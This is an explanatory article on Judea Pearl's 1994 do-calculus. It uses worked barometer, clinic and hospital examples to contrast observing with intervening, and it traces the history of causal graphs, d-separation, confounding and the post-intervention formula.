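# Pearl's probabilistic calculus of actions: seeing, doing and choosing

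## Conditional probability, causal graphs and the barometer example

Do-calculus is a set of three rules for calculating the effects of an action from probabilities and a diagram of causes and effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl published it in 1994, in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*. It depends on the distinction between observing a variable's value and setting that value. Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of an outcome y given that someone has observed the variable X to have the value x, and P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y given that someone has intervened to set X to x. Researchers in statistics, epidemiology, economics and artificial intelligence use the distinction to estimate the effects of treatments and policies, often from data collected without an experiment. Philosophers have also applied it to the theory of rational choice.

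Pearl introduces the distinction between seeing and doing with two reports about a barometer. In one, somebody has looked at the barometer and seen that it reads x. In the other, somebody has moved the needle to x. If x is a low reading, the first report is a reason to expect a storm, but the second gives no information about the weather. Yet the ordinary rule for revising probabilities gives the same answer for both, because it treats each report only as the fact that the barometer reads x.

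### The two reports in numbers

Suppose the air pressure is low on 30 percent of days. The barometer reads low with probability 0.95 when the pressure is low and with probability 0.05 when it is not. A storm follows with probability 0.8 under low pressure and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose also that the reading and the storm both depend on the pressure and have no other connection. The overall probability of a storm is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

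In a hypothetical 10,000 days on which nobody touches the barometer, the pressure is low on 3,000, and the barometer reads low on 2,850 of those. It also reads low, wrongly, on 350 of the other 7,000 days, for a total of 3,200 days with a low reading. Storms follow on 2,280 of the 2,850 days (80 percent) and on 35 of the 350 (10 percent). The share of low-reading days that end in a storm is therefore 2,315 / 3,200, or about 0.72.

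That share is a conditional probability. The probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

provided P(B) is above zero. To condition on B is to throw out every case in which B is false and rescale the rest so that their probabilities again add up to one. Because P(A and B) also equals P(B | A) × P(A), the definition leads at once to Bayes' rule:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

Bayes' rule lets one reason from an effect back to its cause. Here the probability of low pressure given a low reading is 0.95 × 0.3 / 0.32, or about 0.89, and this likely low pressure accounts for nearly all of the storm risk given that reading.

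Now suppose someone pushes the needle down to "low" every morning for 10,000 days. The reading is low on all of them, but the pressure is still low on only 3,000. Storms follow on 3,100 days, as they would have anyway, so the probability of a storm given that the reading was set low is still 0.31. Conditioning on "the reading is low" in the original probabilities would have given 0.72. That is wrong here because a low reading is normally evidence of low pressure, but a forced one gives no information about the pressure.

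*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a starker example with two dice. Someone who learns that the dice sum to 2 knows that their difference is zero, since both must show a one. If they instead decide to announce "2" whatever the dice show, they learn nothing about the dice, and the probability of a zero difference stays at 1/6.

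A probability distribution over the possible states of the world determines, through Bayes' rule, how to update beliefs after any observation, but it does not determine how to update them after an action. Pearl adds a causal graph to the distribution to supply the missing information.

### Causal graphs and the product formula

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows between them. Each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and no route along the arrows ever leads back to where it started. The variables with an arrow into X are the parents of X, and the variables that one can reach from X by following arrows forward are its descendants. For the weather example the graph is

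reading ← pressure → storm.

Pressure is the only parent of the barometer reading and the storm, which are both its descendants. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If condensation were added, the arrow from pressure to storm would be replaced by one from pressure to condensation and another from condensation to storm. Missing arrows matter at least as much as those present. For example, omitting an arrow from reading to storm means claiming that the needle has no direct effect on the weather.

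The graph also constrains the probabilities. Any distribution over several variables factors by the chain rule: the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Put the variables in an order in which causes come before their effects. If each variable is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are known, then everything except the parents drops out of each term, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows, and what remains is the product formula:

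P(x1, ..., xn) = P(x1 | parents of X1) × ... × P(xn | parents of Xn).

In the weather example, the joint distribution is P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure). The probability of low pressure, a low reading and a storm is therefore 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.228. Specifying the whole distribution this way takes five numbers, whereas an unrestricted distribution over three yes-or-no variables takes seven. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables, which was a large part of why such graphs first appealed to computer scientists.

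The assumption about parents and non-descendants, called the Markov condition, can fail. Pearl derives it by assuming that each variable depends on its parents and its own random disturbance, and that the disturbances are independent of one another. If the graph omits a common cause of two variables, their disturbances are no longer independent and the formula fails. Coarse measurement can also make it fail. Suppose the graph records pressure only as "low" or "not low", but the storm depends on how low it is. A good barometer then gives information about the storm even to someone who already knows that the pressure is low, so the factorisation above is wrong.

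### Blocked and open paths

The product formula implies many independences besides the ones that went into it, and deriving them by algebra is tedious. With the d-separation test, one can find them by inspecting the graph. The test is applied to paths, which are routes between two variables that follow arrows in either direction and visit no variable twice. A path is open if information can travel along it and blocked otherwise. Whether it is open depends on the variables between its endpoints and which of them are already known.

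*Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2014) uses an everyday example in which the season influences whether it rains and whether the garden sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

- **Chain:** rain → wet → slippery. Rain makes a slippery pavement more likely, so the path is open. Once one knows whether the pavement is wet, news about the rain adds nothing on how slippery it is. Knowing the middle variable blocks the path.
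- **Fork:** rain ← season → sprinkler. A running sprinkler suggests a dry season and therefore less rain, although neither causes the other. Knowing the season blocks this path as well.
- **Collider:** rain → wet ← sprinkler. Here the rule turns round. The path is blocked as long as one knows nothing about the pavement, and learning that it is wet opens it.

A small calculation shows how observing a collider, here the wet pavement, can make its independent causes dependent. With the season fixed, suppose rain and the sprinkler each have an independent probability of 1/2, and the pavement is wet whenever at least one of them occurs. The pavement is wet in three of the four equally likely cases, and the sprinkler is on in two of those three, so learning that the pavement is wet raises the sprinkler's probability from 1/2 to 2/3. If we then learn that it rained, only two cases remain and the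 sprinkler is on in one, so its probability falls back to 1/2. The rain explains the wet pavement, which is no longer a reason to suspect the sprinkler. Learning only that the pavement is slippery also makes rain and the sprinkler dependent, because slipperiness is evidence of wetness.

A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that obeys the product formula for that graph. The season alone d-separates rain and sprinkler, because it blocks the path through the fork, and the collider at the wet pavement blocks the other path. The season and slipperiness together do not d-separate them, because slipperiness is a descendant of the collider and conditioning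 on it opens that second path.

Two variables can be independent even when an open path connects them. If a cause acts on an effect along two routes, the two influences can cancel exactly. Such cancellation would be a numerical coincidence, and researchers who infer graphs from data usually assume that it has not happened.

In the weather example, the only path between the barometer reading and the storm is the fork through pressure. This path is open when we don't know the pressure, so a low reading raises the probability of a storm from 0.31 to 0.72. If we know the pressure is low, the probability of a storm is 0.8 whatever the reading.

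### Confounders

A confounder is a common cause of an act and an outcome. It correlates the two whether or not the act affects the outcome. When the act is setting the barometer, the confounder is pressure, which is obvious, but in practice confounders are usually harder to spot. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation may be more likely to enrol, and also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Comparing people who enrolled with people who didn't therefore mixes the effect of the training with differences in who chose to take it.

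A confounder can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment as well as exaggerate it, as a clinic example in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) shows. Patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment A to everyone aged 0.8 or above and treatment B to everyone younger. A patient on A recovers if their age is below 0.4. Treatment B is somewhat worse, so its cut-off for recovery is lower. The paper doesn't specify how much lower, so this report uses a cut-off of 0.2.

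Treatment A is the better choice, since 40 percent of patients would recover if the clinic gave it to everybody, compared with 20 percent for B. In the clinic's records, though, B looks better. A quarter of the patients on B recover, while nobody on A does, because everyone on A is old. Adding more patients would not correct this, because the records are accurate, but the recovery rates in them reflect age as well as treatment. In the causal graph, age opens a path between treatment and recovery that is separate from the arrow representing the treatment's real effect.

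### One distribution, several graphs

A probability distribution, however detailed, does not settle such questions without a graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes how Hans Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes tried to define causes as events that raise the probability of their effects, with further conditions to exclude cases like the barometer, an example it credits to Richard Jeffrey in 1969. The further conditions are essential, partly because probability-raising works in both directions. In the numbers above, a storm is more likely after a low reading (0.72) than after any other (0.12), and a low reading is more likely on days with a storm (0.75) than on days without one (0.13).

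The weather numbers are enough to show that the distribution underdetermines the graph. Suppose someone believed that the needle drives the pressure and the pressure drives the storm:

reading → pressure → storm.

This graph needs different inputs. The reading is low with probability 0.32, the pressure is low with probability 0.89 after a low reading and 0.02 otherwise, and the storm depends on the pressure as before. Multiplying the unrounded values gives the same joint probabilities as the original graph. For example, low pressure, a low reading and a storm again occur together with probability 0.228. No number of observations of an untouched barometer could therefore distinguish the two graphs. A third graph, in which the storm lowers the pressure and the pressure lowers the reading, fits equally well.

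The three graphs give the same probabilities for everything that can be observed. In each, the probability of a storm is 0.72 given a low barometer reading and 0.8 given low pressure. But they give different probabilities for the effects of actions. Setting a variable from outside cuts it off from its usual causes, so its value is no longer evidence about them, while its effects follow as usual.

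| Graph | Probability of a storm after setting the reading low | Probability of a storm after forcing the pressure low |
|---|---|---|
| reading ← pressure → storm | 0.31 | 0.8 |
| reading → pressure → storm | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| storm → pressure → reading | 0.31 | 0.31 |

If the second graph were right, one could cause a storm by pushing a barometer's needle. Everyone knows the graph is wrong from their understanding of barometers, which the joint probabilities do not include. Papineau (1978) had raised a related problem for accounts that reduce causation to regular succession. A fall in pressure leads to condensation, which brings rain, and it also makes the barometer fall. Rain would have followed even if the barometer had not fallen, but not without the condensation. Papineau argued that regularities alone cannot distinguish the intermediate step from the side effect.

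Thomas Verma and Pearl showed that, when no common cause is missing, two graphs fit the same distributions if and only if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them. The three weather graphs connect the same pairs and have no colliders, so they fit the same distributions. A fourth graph, reading → pressure ← storm, has a collider at pressure and would make the reading and the storm independent, which they are not. Observation can therefore rule out the fourth graph but cannot distinguish among the other three.

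Extra information can narrow the choice further. If the pressure changes first, the needle second and the storm comes last, only the original graph remains possible, provided that no common cause is missing and the graph has no arrows the data do not need. Assumptions about the mathematical form of the dependence can also help. If every effect is a linear function of its causes plus an independent disturbance, and the disturbances are not normally distributed, the distribution determines a single graph. None of this extra information comes from the distribution itself, so someone has to supply and defend it.

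Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the weather example is typical. For almost every causal model, in the sense that almost every real number is irrational, another model has all the same observational probabilities but gives a different effect for some action. Their theorem rules out any general method for inferring the effects of actions from observations alone, but it does not rule out methods that also use a causal graph.

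## How actions were represented before 1994

A probability distribution alone does not represent actions, so planning with probabilities required something more. Decision theorists usually added a separate distribution for each action, writing P_A for the probabilities that hold if somebody does A, and P_B for B. Pearl objects that the letters only distinguish one distribution from another. They don't specify what an action directly brings about, and the theory has no way to join them with "and" or "or".

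### Doing two things at once

Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch in the hall and another on the landing. Both are down and the lamp is off. Let A be the action of flipping the hall switch up, and B the action of flipping the landing switch up. Either action alone lights the lamp. In normal staircase wiring, the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, so doing both leaves it off. If the switches are wired in parallel, doing both turns it on. The two wirings give the same P_A, P_B and initial state, so no calculation from those distributions could give the probabilities for A and B together.

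One could write down a distribution in advance for every combination of acts, but Pearl calls this "an insurmountable task by any standard". Twenty switches that somebody can put up, put down or leave alone allow 3^20 − 1 combinations of acts, or nearly 3.5 billion.

A causal graph replaces that list with one mechanism for each variable, a function that determines the variable's value from its parents and a random disturbance. Doing A and B together overrides the mechanisms of the two switches but leaves the lamp's mechanism, the wiring, unchanged. The arrows alone don't determine the result, since hall → lamp ← landing fits both wirings. Someone still has to find out what the lamp does with both switches up, from a wiring diagram or from days when both happened to be up, but only once, because the same mechanism applies to every action on the switches.

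### Influence diagrams

Decision analysts represented actions as part of a diagram. In an influence diagram, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson described in 1981, squares stand for decisions, ovals for uncertain quantities and a diamond for the value of the result to the decision maker. The analyst assigns probabilities to each uncertain quantity for every combination of values of its parents, which may include decisions. Ross Shachter published a method for evaluating such diagrams in 1986.

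This does handle the barometer example. The analyst adds a node for squeezing the barometer, with an arrow to the reading, and conditions on "somebody squeezed it until it read x". Squeezing is connected to the air pressure only through the reading, where their arrows collide, so learning that somebody squeezed the barometer leaves the probability of a storm at 0.31.

Pearl had two complaints about influence diagrams. First, the analyst must think of every relevant action beforehand. Diagnosing a faulty circuit would require a node for each component that somebody might replace and each point where they might connect a voltage source, although anyone who understands the circuit diagram can work out the effects of these actions without such a list. Second, an influence diagram provides a procedure for computing answers but no rules for deriving one statement about an action from others. The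 lack of rules matters little when the analyst has entered all the probabilities, but Pearl's paper is about the case where the analyst knows the graph and only some of the probabilities.

It was also unclear what the arrows meant. Heckerman and Shachter's *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, from the same 1994 conference as Pearl's paper, explains that decision analysts had avoided causal language, largely because they had no precise definition of a cause. A missing arrow in an ordinary influence diagram means only that the probabilities don't change. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of a bet on a fair coin. The probability of winning is 1/2 whether one bets on heads or tails, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to winning, even though, for any particular toss, the choice of bet determines whether one wins.

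Heckerman and Shachter repair this by defining causes in terms of decisions. Roughly, the causes of x are a smallest set of variables such that, once their values are fixed, the available decisions have no further effect on x. Causes then depend on what people can do, so a person's genotype has no causes until gene therapy makes it possible to alter it. Pearl instead takes the causal mechanisms as given and derives the effects of decisions from them.

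In practice the two approaches are similar. Heckerman and Shachter use a "set decision", a node whose options are to set a variable to one of its values or to do nothing. Pearl's regime variable is the same device, an added parent of X that determines whether X follows its usual causes or takes a value from outside. Pearl's complaint about listing actions in advance therefore applies only to extra nodes that need their own probabilities, such as "squeeze the barometer". A regime variable works the same way for every variable, so one can add it after finishing the diagram.

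### The delta rule and three problems of planning

Researchers who built planning programs described actions by their effects. STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, stores a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete for each action. BURIDAN, which Nicholas Kushmerick and colleagues described in 1993, assigns a probability to each set of changes an action could cause. For example, pressing a worn switch might turn it on with probability 0.9 and do nothing otherwise.

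These systems assume that making q true changes q, if it was false, and nothing else. Pearl calls this assumption the delta rule. It is a special case of David Lewis's imaging because it selects, from the states in which q is true, the one that differs from the present state in the fewest facts.

The delta rule fails, for example, in a kitchen where one circuit breaker feeds both a fridge and a lamp, and the lamp also has a wall switch. If everything is on and someone trips the breaker, the rule changes the breaker to off but leaves the fridge and lamp on, which the wiring doesn't allow.

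The *frame problem* is how to specify what an action leaves unchanged without a separate statement for each fact. Tripping the breaker doesn't move the wall switch or unlock the front door, and the delta rule covers all such facts at once. It does so by leaving out the action's indirect effects, and working those out is the *ramification problem*. When the breaker trips, the lamp goes out, the fridge stops and the milk warms up. A programmer could add these effects to the action's lists by hand, but would have to do the same for every other action that cuts the power, with exceptions for a lamp that was already off or a fridge with a backup battery.

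The *concurrent-actions problem* is how to predict the combined effect of actions performed at the same time. Suppose one person turns on a lamp's wall switch while another trips the breaker. If the programmer has listed "lamp on" as the effect of the first action and "lamp off" as the effect of the second, the lists contradict each other and don't determine whether the lamp will be on.

A causal graph for the kitchen has the arrows breaker → fridge → milk and breaker → lamp ← wall switch. Tripping the breaker overrides only the mechanism that normally sets its position. The lamp, fridge and milk respond through their own unchanged mechanisms, while the front door's probabilities stay the same because it is not a descendant of the breaker. If one person trips the breaker while another closes the wall switch, the two actions override both mechanisms, and the lamp stays dark because it needs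 power as well as a closed switch. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, add that applying the parts of a compound action to the model in a different order gives the same result.

Pearl's formula for the effect of an action only partly solves the frame problem, however, because it starts from general knowledge of the kitchen, before anyone has looked at it. Suppose someone has just felt that the milk is cold and then trips the breaker. Whether the milk is still cold a minute later depends on how long it stays cold, which the arrows don't show. To deal with this, Goldszmidt and Pearl add the assumption that a property persists unless something causes it to stop. Pearl acknowledged the gap in 1994 and left it to other papers.

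Descendants of the older planning languages kept the named actions. Tran and Baral (2004), in *Encoding probabilistic causal model in probabilistic action language*, translated Pearl's models into one of these languages. In their translation, each variable has a flag, and its usual equation applies only while the flag is down. An action that sets the variable also raises the flag. They proved that the translation preserves the answers to probabilistic questions about interventions. A later action can also lower the flag and restore the equation, as when someone lets go of a thermostat they have been holding down. In Pearl's model, an overridden mechanism stays overridden unless the modeller includes a separate copy of the variable for each moment.

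### Where the idea of overriding an equation came from

The idea that an action replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged goes back to a 1943 paper by the economist Trygve Haavelmo, according to Pearl (2014) in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*. Haavelmo considered a government that uses spending to hold national income at a chosen level. The equations for consumption and private investment stay the same, but the equation for income gains a term for government spending, which takes whatever value keeps income at that level.

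A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why economists needed this:

consumption = 0.5 × income + e

income = consumption + investment

Here e stands for chance variation in spending habits. Solving the equations gives income = 2 × (e + investment), so a burst of spending raises both consumption and income. If e and investment are independent and have equal variance, an extra unit of income in the economic records therefore goes with 0.75 extra units of consumption on average. But if the government raises income by one unit, consumption rises by only 0.5, because the government's decision isn't evidence of a burst of spending. Haavelmo called it "only natural" to use the original consumption equation for this prediction.

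In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified the procedure by "wiping out" the equation for the controlled variable and putting a constant in its place. Herbert Simon, in his work on causal ordering from 1953 onwards, connected equations with arrows. An equation can be solved for any variable in it, so by itself it has no direction. Simon treated each equation as a separate mechanism and took the direction of causation from the order in which the equations determine the variables. Pearl's 1994 model builds on this, with one function relating each variable to its parents.

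In Haavelmo's example, consumption and income influence each other, but a causal graph does not allow such a loop. Heckman and Pinto (2013), in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, object that these graphs in general cannot handle simultaneous causation, which they regard as one of Haavelmo's central contributions. Pearl (1995) had already conceded part of this in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*. He wrote that deleting an equation still defines the effect of an action when there are loops, but that d-separation needs extending and the effects become harder to compute. The objection therefore seems to apply more to the 1994 calculus than to the idea of overriding an equation.

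Several people then arrived at formulas for the probabilities after an action. The epidemiologist James Robins published one in 1986 for sequences of treatments, using event trees instead of graphs. *Rank-based Systems* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 1992) gave a version that uses degrees of surprise instead of probabilities. Their later paper contrasts finding a car battery dead with draining it on purpose. Suppose leaving the headlights on all night is surprising to degree 1, and so is a battery dying for no reason, but a battery dying because the headlights were left on is no surprise. Someone who finds the battery dead must then consider both explanations. If they drained it themselves, a dead battery with the headlights off is no longer surprising, but one with the headlights on is still surprising to degree 1, so they have no reason to suspect the headlights.

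The most general result before 1994 that used causal graphs was the Manipulation Theorem of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993). They imagine a complete ban on smoking in a population where drinking influences both smoking and cancer. They add a variable for the ban, in effect a regime variable, as a parent of smoking. To predict cancer under the ban, they weight the cancer rates of non-smoking drinkers and non-smoking abstainers by the shares of drinkers and abstainers in the whole population. Using the shares among present non-smokers would be wrong, because a smaller share of them may drink.

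The theorem modifies the product formula by replacing the factors for the variables that the intervention acts on directly and keeping the others. An intervention may change several variables at once, and a changed variable may keep its old parents. For example, a cigarette tax makes smoking less likely, but income still influences smoking. Pearl notes that his own formula, for fixing a variable at one value, is a special case of the theorem. He also cites the book's remark that Stephen Fienberg had conjectured the formula at a seminar in 1991.

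Spirtes and colleagues mention a limit that also applies to Pearl's formula. A single graph cannot describe a system both before and after an intervention that reverses the direction of a mechanism. For example, a car's engine turns the wheels when the driver accelerates, but the wheels turn the engine when the car rolls downhill.

### What was new in 1994, and the name

The 1994 paper introduced three rules for rewriting a probability that involves an action, step by step, using only the graph. The rewriting sometimes produces an expression that contains only observed quantities, even when some variables are hidden. Pearl presents the account of actions as replaced mechanisms as a review of earlier work, and credits Goldszmidt and *Causation, Prediction, and Search* with inspiring the investigation.

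Commentators whose remarks were printed with Pearl's 1995 *Biometrika* paper drew a similar line between what was already known and what was new. Robins wrote that he had published the formula for the effect of an action, when every variable is observed, in 1986, but he called the graphical rules for hidden variables "remarkable and path-breaking". Fienberg, Glymour and Spirtes pointed out that the rules follow from the Markov condition if one treats an intervention as conditioning on a regime variable. The rules therefore need no assumptions beyond those in the 1993 book, though nobody had derived them from it.

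Pearl presented the three rules in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* at the 1994 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Many accounts date them to the *Biometrika* paper, which has the same rules with the same descriptive titles, reached far more statisticians, and includes full proofs in an appendix. The *Biometrika* paper cites the conference paper, but the journal received the manuscript in May 1994, so Pearl was working on the two at about the same time.

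The notation alternated between do(x) and set(x) before Pearl settled on do(x). Goldszmidt and Pearl wrote do(x) in 1992, and Pearl wrote set(x) in 1993. The 1994 paper returns to do(x), apart from one stray set(X = x) in a passage on random policies, and the *Biometrika* paper uses set(x). The name "do-calculus" came later. Pearl wrote of an "action calculus" in 1994 and an "intervention calculus" in 1995. By 2013 Heckman and Pinto were using "do-calculus" as the standard name, and Pearl's 2014 article on Haavelmo applies it to the 1994 paper.

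## An action as the replacement of a causal mechanism

Pearl writes the function that determines a variable Xi in a causal graph as

Xi = fi(parents of Xi, ei),

where ei is a random disturbance, independent of the others, that represents every influence the modeller has left out. The right-hand side determines the left and not the other way round. As Pearl explains in the *Biometrika* paper, each equation holds whatever changes occur in the others. An equation for recovery from an illness, for example, gives the result for any combination of treatment and severity, including combinations that no doctor would choose.

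Suppose an illness is severe in half of all patients (Z = 1) and mild in the rest (Z = 0). Doctors treat 80 percent of the severe cases and 20 percent of the mild ones (X = 1 for treatment, 0 for none). Severe patients recover (Y = 1) with probability 0.5 if treated and 0.4 if not. For mild patients the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. The graph has arrows from severity to treatment and from both to recovery. If each disturbance is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, three equations produce all these probabilities:

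Z = 1 if eZ < 0.5, otherwise 0

X = 1 if eX < 0.2 + 0.6 × Z, otherwise 0

Y = 1 if eY < 0.8 − 0.4 × Z + 0.1 × X, otherwise 0

Each disturbance is independent of every variable that comes before its own, so the probability of recovery depends only on severity and treatment. The product formula follows:

P(z, x, y) = P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z).

### Replacing the function for treatment

The action do(X = 1) replaces the second equation with X = 1 and leaves the equations for severity and recovery unchanged. Pearl calls this an atomic intervention. Critics doubt that many real actions change only one mechanism.

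If the hospital treats everybody, half the patients are still severe, so the probability of recovery is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. If it treats nobody, the probability is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60. The hospital's records suggest the opposite. Under the doctors' usual practice, 1,000 patients would on average divide like this:

| Severity | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered |
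|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| All | 500 | 290 | 500 | 360 |

Treatment raises the probability of recovery by 0.1 for both severely and mildly ill patients. Yet it looks harmful, with only 58 percent of treated patients recovering compared with 72 percent of the untreated, because four in five treated patients were severely ill before treatment.

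Other functions would fit the same probabilities. In the equations above, treatment never harms anyone, because a patient whose eY is low enough to recover without treatment also recovers with it. Suppose instead that severe patients recover untreated if eY is below 0.4, and recover with treatment if eY is above 0.5. The recovery rates are still 0.4 and 0.5, but treatment now saves half the severe patients and prevents the recovery of another 40 percent. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, describe a more extreme case in which half the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated, so the recovery rate is the same with or without treatment even though it affects every patient.

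The choice between such functions does not affect P(y | do(x)). Pearl points out in the 2014 survey that when the disturbances are independent, the graph and the conditional probabilities are enough to calculate this probability. The functions matter for questions about individuals, such as whether a particular patient who recovered would have recovered without treatment.

### The regime variable

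Pearl also gives an equivalent form of the model that leaves the functions alone and adds the regime variable F as a parent of X. F is either "idle", which leaves X to its usual causes, or do(x), which sets X to x. In the example, the probability of treatment becomes:

| Value of F | Severe patients | Mild patients |
|---|---|---|
| idle | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| do(X = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| do(X = 0) | 0 | 0 |

With F in the graph, intervening is a case of ordinary conditioning, because P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y given that F = do(x). Conditioning on F = do(X = 1) gives a recovery probability of 0.70. Conditioning on F = idle and X = 1, as a reader of the hospital records does, gives 0.58. The patient is treated in both cases, but the probabilities differ because a doctor's decision to treat is evidence about severity, whereas F has no parents and so its value gives no such evidence.

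The prior probabilities of the regime variable can be arbitrary, because any question about an action or an observation specifies the regime. The prior would matter to someone who knew that a patient had been treated but not under which regime. If half of all patients were under the usual practice, a quarter under do(X = 1) and a quarter under do(X = 0), a treated patient's probability of recovery would be 0.64, halfway between 0.58 and 0.70.

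Pearl also allows F to take functions as values, so F can select any new rule for X, not only a constant. The statistician Philip Dawid later based a separate account of causation on regime variables.

### The post-intervention formula

The formula for the effect of an action follows from the table. Setting F to do(x) changes the probabilities of X given its parents and no others. In the product formula, the factor P(xi | parents of Xi) becomes 1 when xi = x and 0 otherwise, while the other factors stay as they were. Therefore

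P(x1, ..., xn | do(Xi = x)) = the product of P(xj | parents of Xj) over every j except i, if xi = x,

and the probability is 0 if xi has any other value. In the example, P(z, y | do(X = 1)) = P(z) × P(y | X = 1, z), and adding up the cases with recovery gives 0.70 again.

Deleting a factor is the same as dividing by it, so for xi = x one can also write

P(x1, ..., xn | do(Xi = x)) = P(x1, ..., xn) / P(xi | parents of Xi).

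Intervening and conditioning both discard the cases in which X has the wrong value and scale up the rest. Conditioning divides the weight of every remaining case by the same number, P(x), which is 0.5 for treatment. Each of the 500 treated patients then counts twice, and 290 recoveries become 580 in 1,000. Intervening divides each weight by the probability of treatment for that kind of patient. A treated severe patient counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and a treated mild patient 1/0.2 = 5 times, because mild patients are scarce among the treated. The 200 severe recoveries then count as 250 and the 90 mild ones as 450, which makes 700 in 1,000.

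The division is impossible if some kind of patient never gets the treatment. In the clinic that Park and Lee describe, only patients aged 0.8 or above received treatment A, so the records contain no younger patients on A to count more heavily. The functions still define what would happen if the clinic gave A to everybody, but one cannot work it out from the records alone. The formula is also unusable as it stands if nobody recorded severity, because P(x | z) and P(y | x, z) are both unknown.

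### What an action leaves unchanged

Pearl lists three properties of the formula. The first is that do(x) can affect only the descendants of X. The equation for a non-descendant does not contain X or anything that depends on X, so replacing the function for X cannot change the non-descendant's value. For example, severity is not a descendant of treatment, so treating everybody leaves the share of severe cases at 0.5, although the share among patients whom doctors chose to treat is 0.8. A descendant need not change either, since a treatment may have no effect.

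According to the second property, once the values of X and its parents are known, it makes no difference whether X came about naturally or by intervention:

P(s | do(x), parents of X) = P(s | x, parents of X)

for any set of variables S. A severe patient on the treatment recovers with probability 0.5 whether a doctor chose the treatment or an outsider imposed it. The graph with F in it shows why. One path from F to recovery is F → treatment → recovery, and knowing the treatment blocks it. The other is F → treatment ← severity → recovery. Treatment is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path at that point, but knowing severity blocks it again at the fork.

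Together the two properties give a convenient way to compute the effect on a single outcome that is not itself a parent of X. The action leaves the parents' probabilities as they were, and given the parents, doing is equivalent to seeing. So

P(y | do(x)) = the sum over all values z of the parents of P(y | x, z) × P(z).

Ordinary conditioning would use the weights P(z | x) instead of P(z). Severity has only two levels, so the difference between the results is a single product. Among treated patients, severity lowers the probability of recovery by 0.4, and the share of severe cases is 0.3 higher than in the population. The observed recovery rate of 0.58 is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 lower than the 0.70 expected under intervention.

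By the third property, that gap disappears if X d-separates its parents from Y. P(y | x, z) is then the same for every z, so the weights have no effect and P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x). In the garden example, rain and the sprinkler affect slipperiness only by wetting the pavement. Someone who finds the pavement wet and someone who has just wetted it with a hose should therefore assign the same probability to its being slippery.

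### When the two agree by accident

Pearl calls this third condition sufficient in the text, but the equation beside it uses "iff" (if and only if). That is too strong, because seeing and doing can give the same probabilities by numerical coincidence even when the condition fails.

One kind of coincidence occurs when influences cancel. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) gives the example of an open window that lets in cold air and also triggers a thermostat, which turns up the heating just enough to compensate. Suppose the open window stirs the curtains too. Seeing the curtains move is then no evidence about the temperature, and neither is shaking them by hand, so seeing and doing agree. Yet the curtains do not d-separate the window from the temperature. A distribution is faithful to its graph if its only independences are those that d-separation implies.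 Meek proved in 1995 that, for variables with finitely many values, probabilities picked at random give a faithful distribution with probability one. Boeken and colleagues extend the idea to distributions of any kind, showing that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it and that a faithful one remains faithful under small enough changes.

Assuming faithfulness would not make the "iff" true, however. Greenland and colleagues note that the effects of differences between two groups can balance out, and it is easy to construct an example with a third level of severity. Suppose the illness is mild, moderate or severe with equal probability. Doctors treat 20 percent of mildly ill patients, who hardly need it, 80 percent of moderately ill patients, and 20 percent of severely ill patients, who are often too weak. The probabilities of recovery are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 with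 treatment and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 without it.

Among treated patients, one in six is mild, four in six are moderate and one in six is severe, so their recovery rate is (0.9 + 4 × 0.7 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.70. If everybody were treated, the rate would be (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5) / 3, which is also 0.70. The recovery rate among untreated patients is 0.60, the same as if nobody were treated. Severity still affects both treatment and recovery, and the distribution is faithful because it has no independences. But mild and severe cases are equally common in every group, so comparing treated with untreated patients gives the correct effect of treatment. If doctors treated 30 percent of the mild cases instead of 20, the recovery rate among treated patients would rise to about 0.72, while the rate if everybody were treated would still be 0.70.

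### Joint actions

An action on several variables removes one factor from the formula for each variable. Suppose the treatment in the original example works only through aftercare. Half of the treated patients receive aftercare, and none of the untreated do. With aftercare, the probability of recovery is 0.6 for severe patients and 1 for mild ones. Without it, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.8, whether or not the patient had the treatment. Averaged over whether patients receive aftercare, these probabilities equal the earlier ones, so treating everybody still gives a recovery probability of 0.70.

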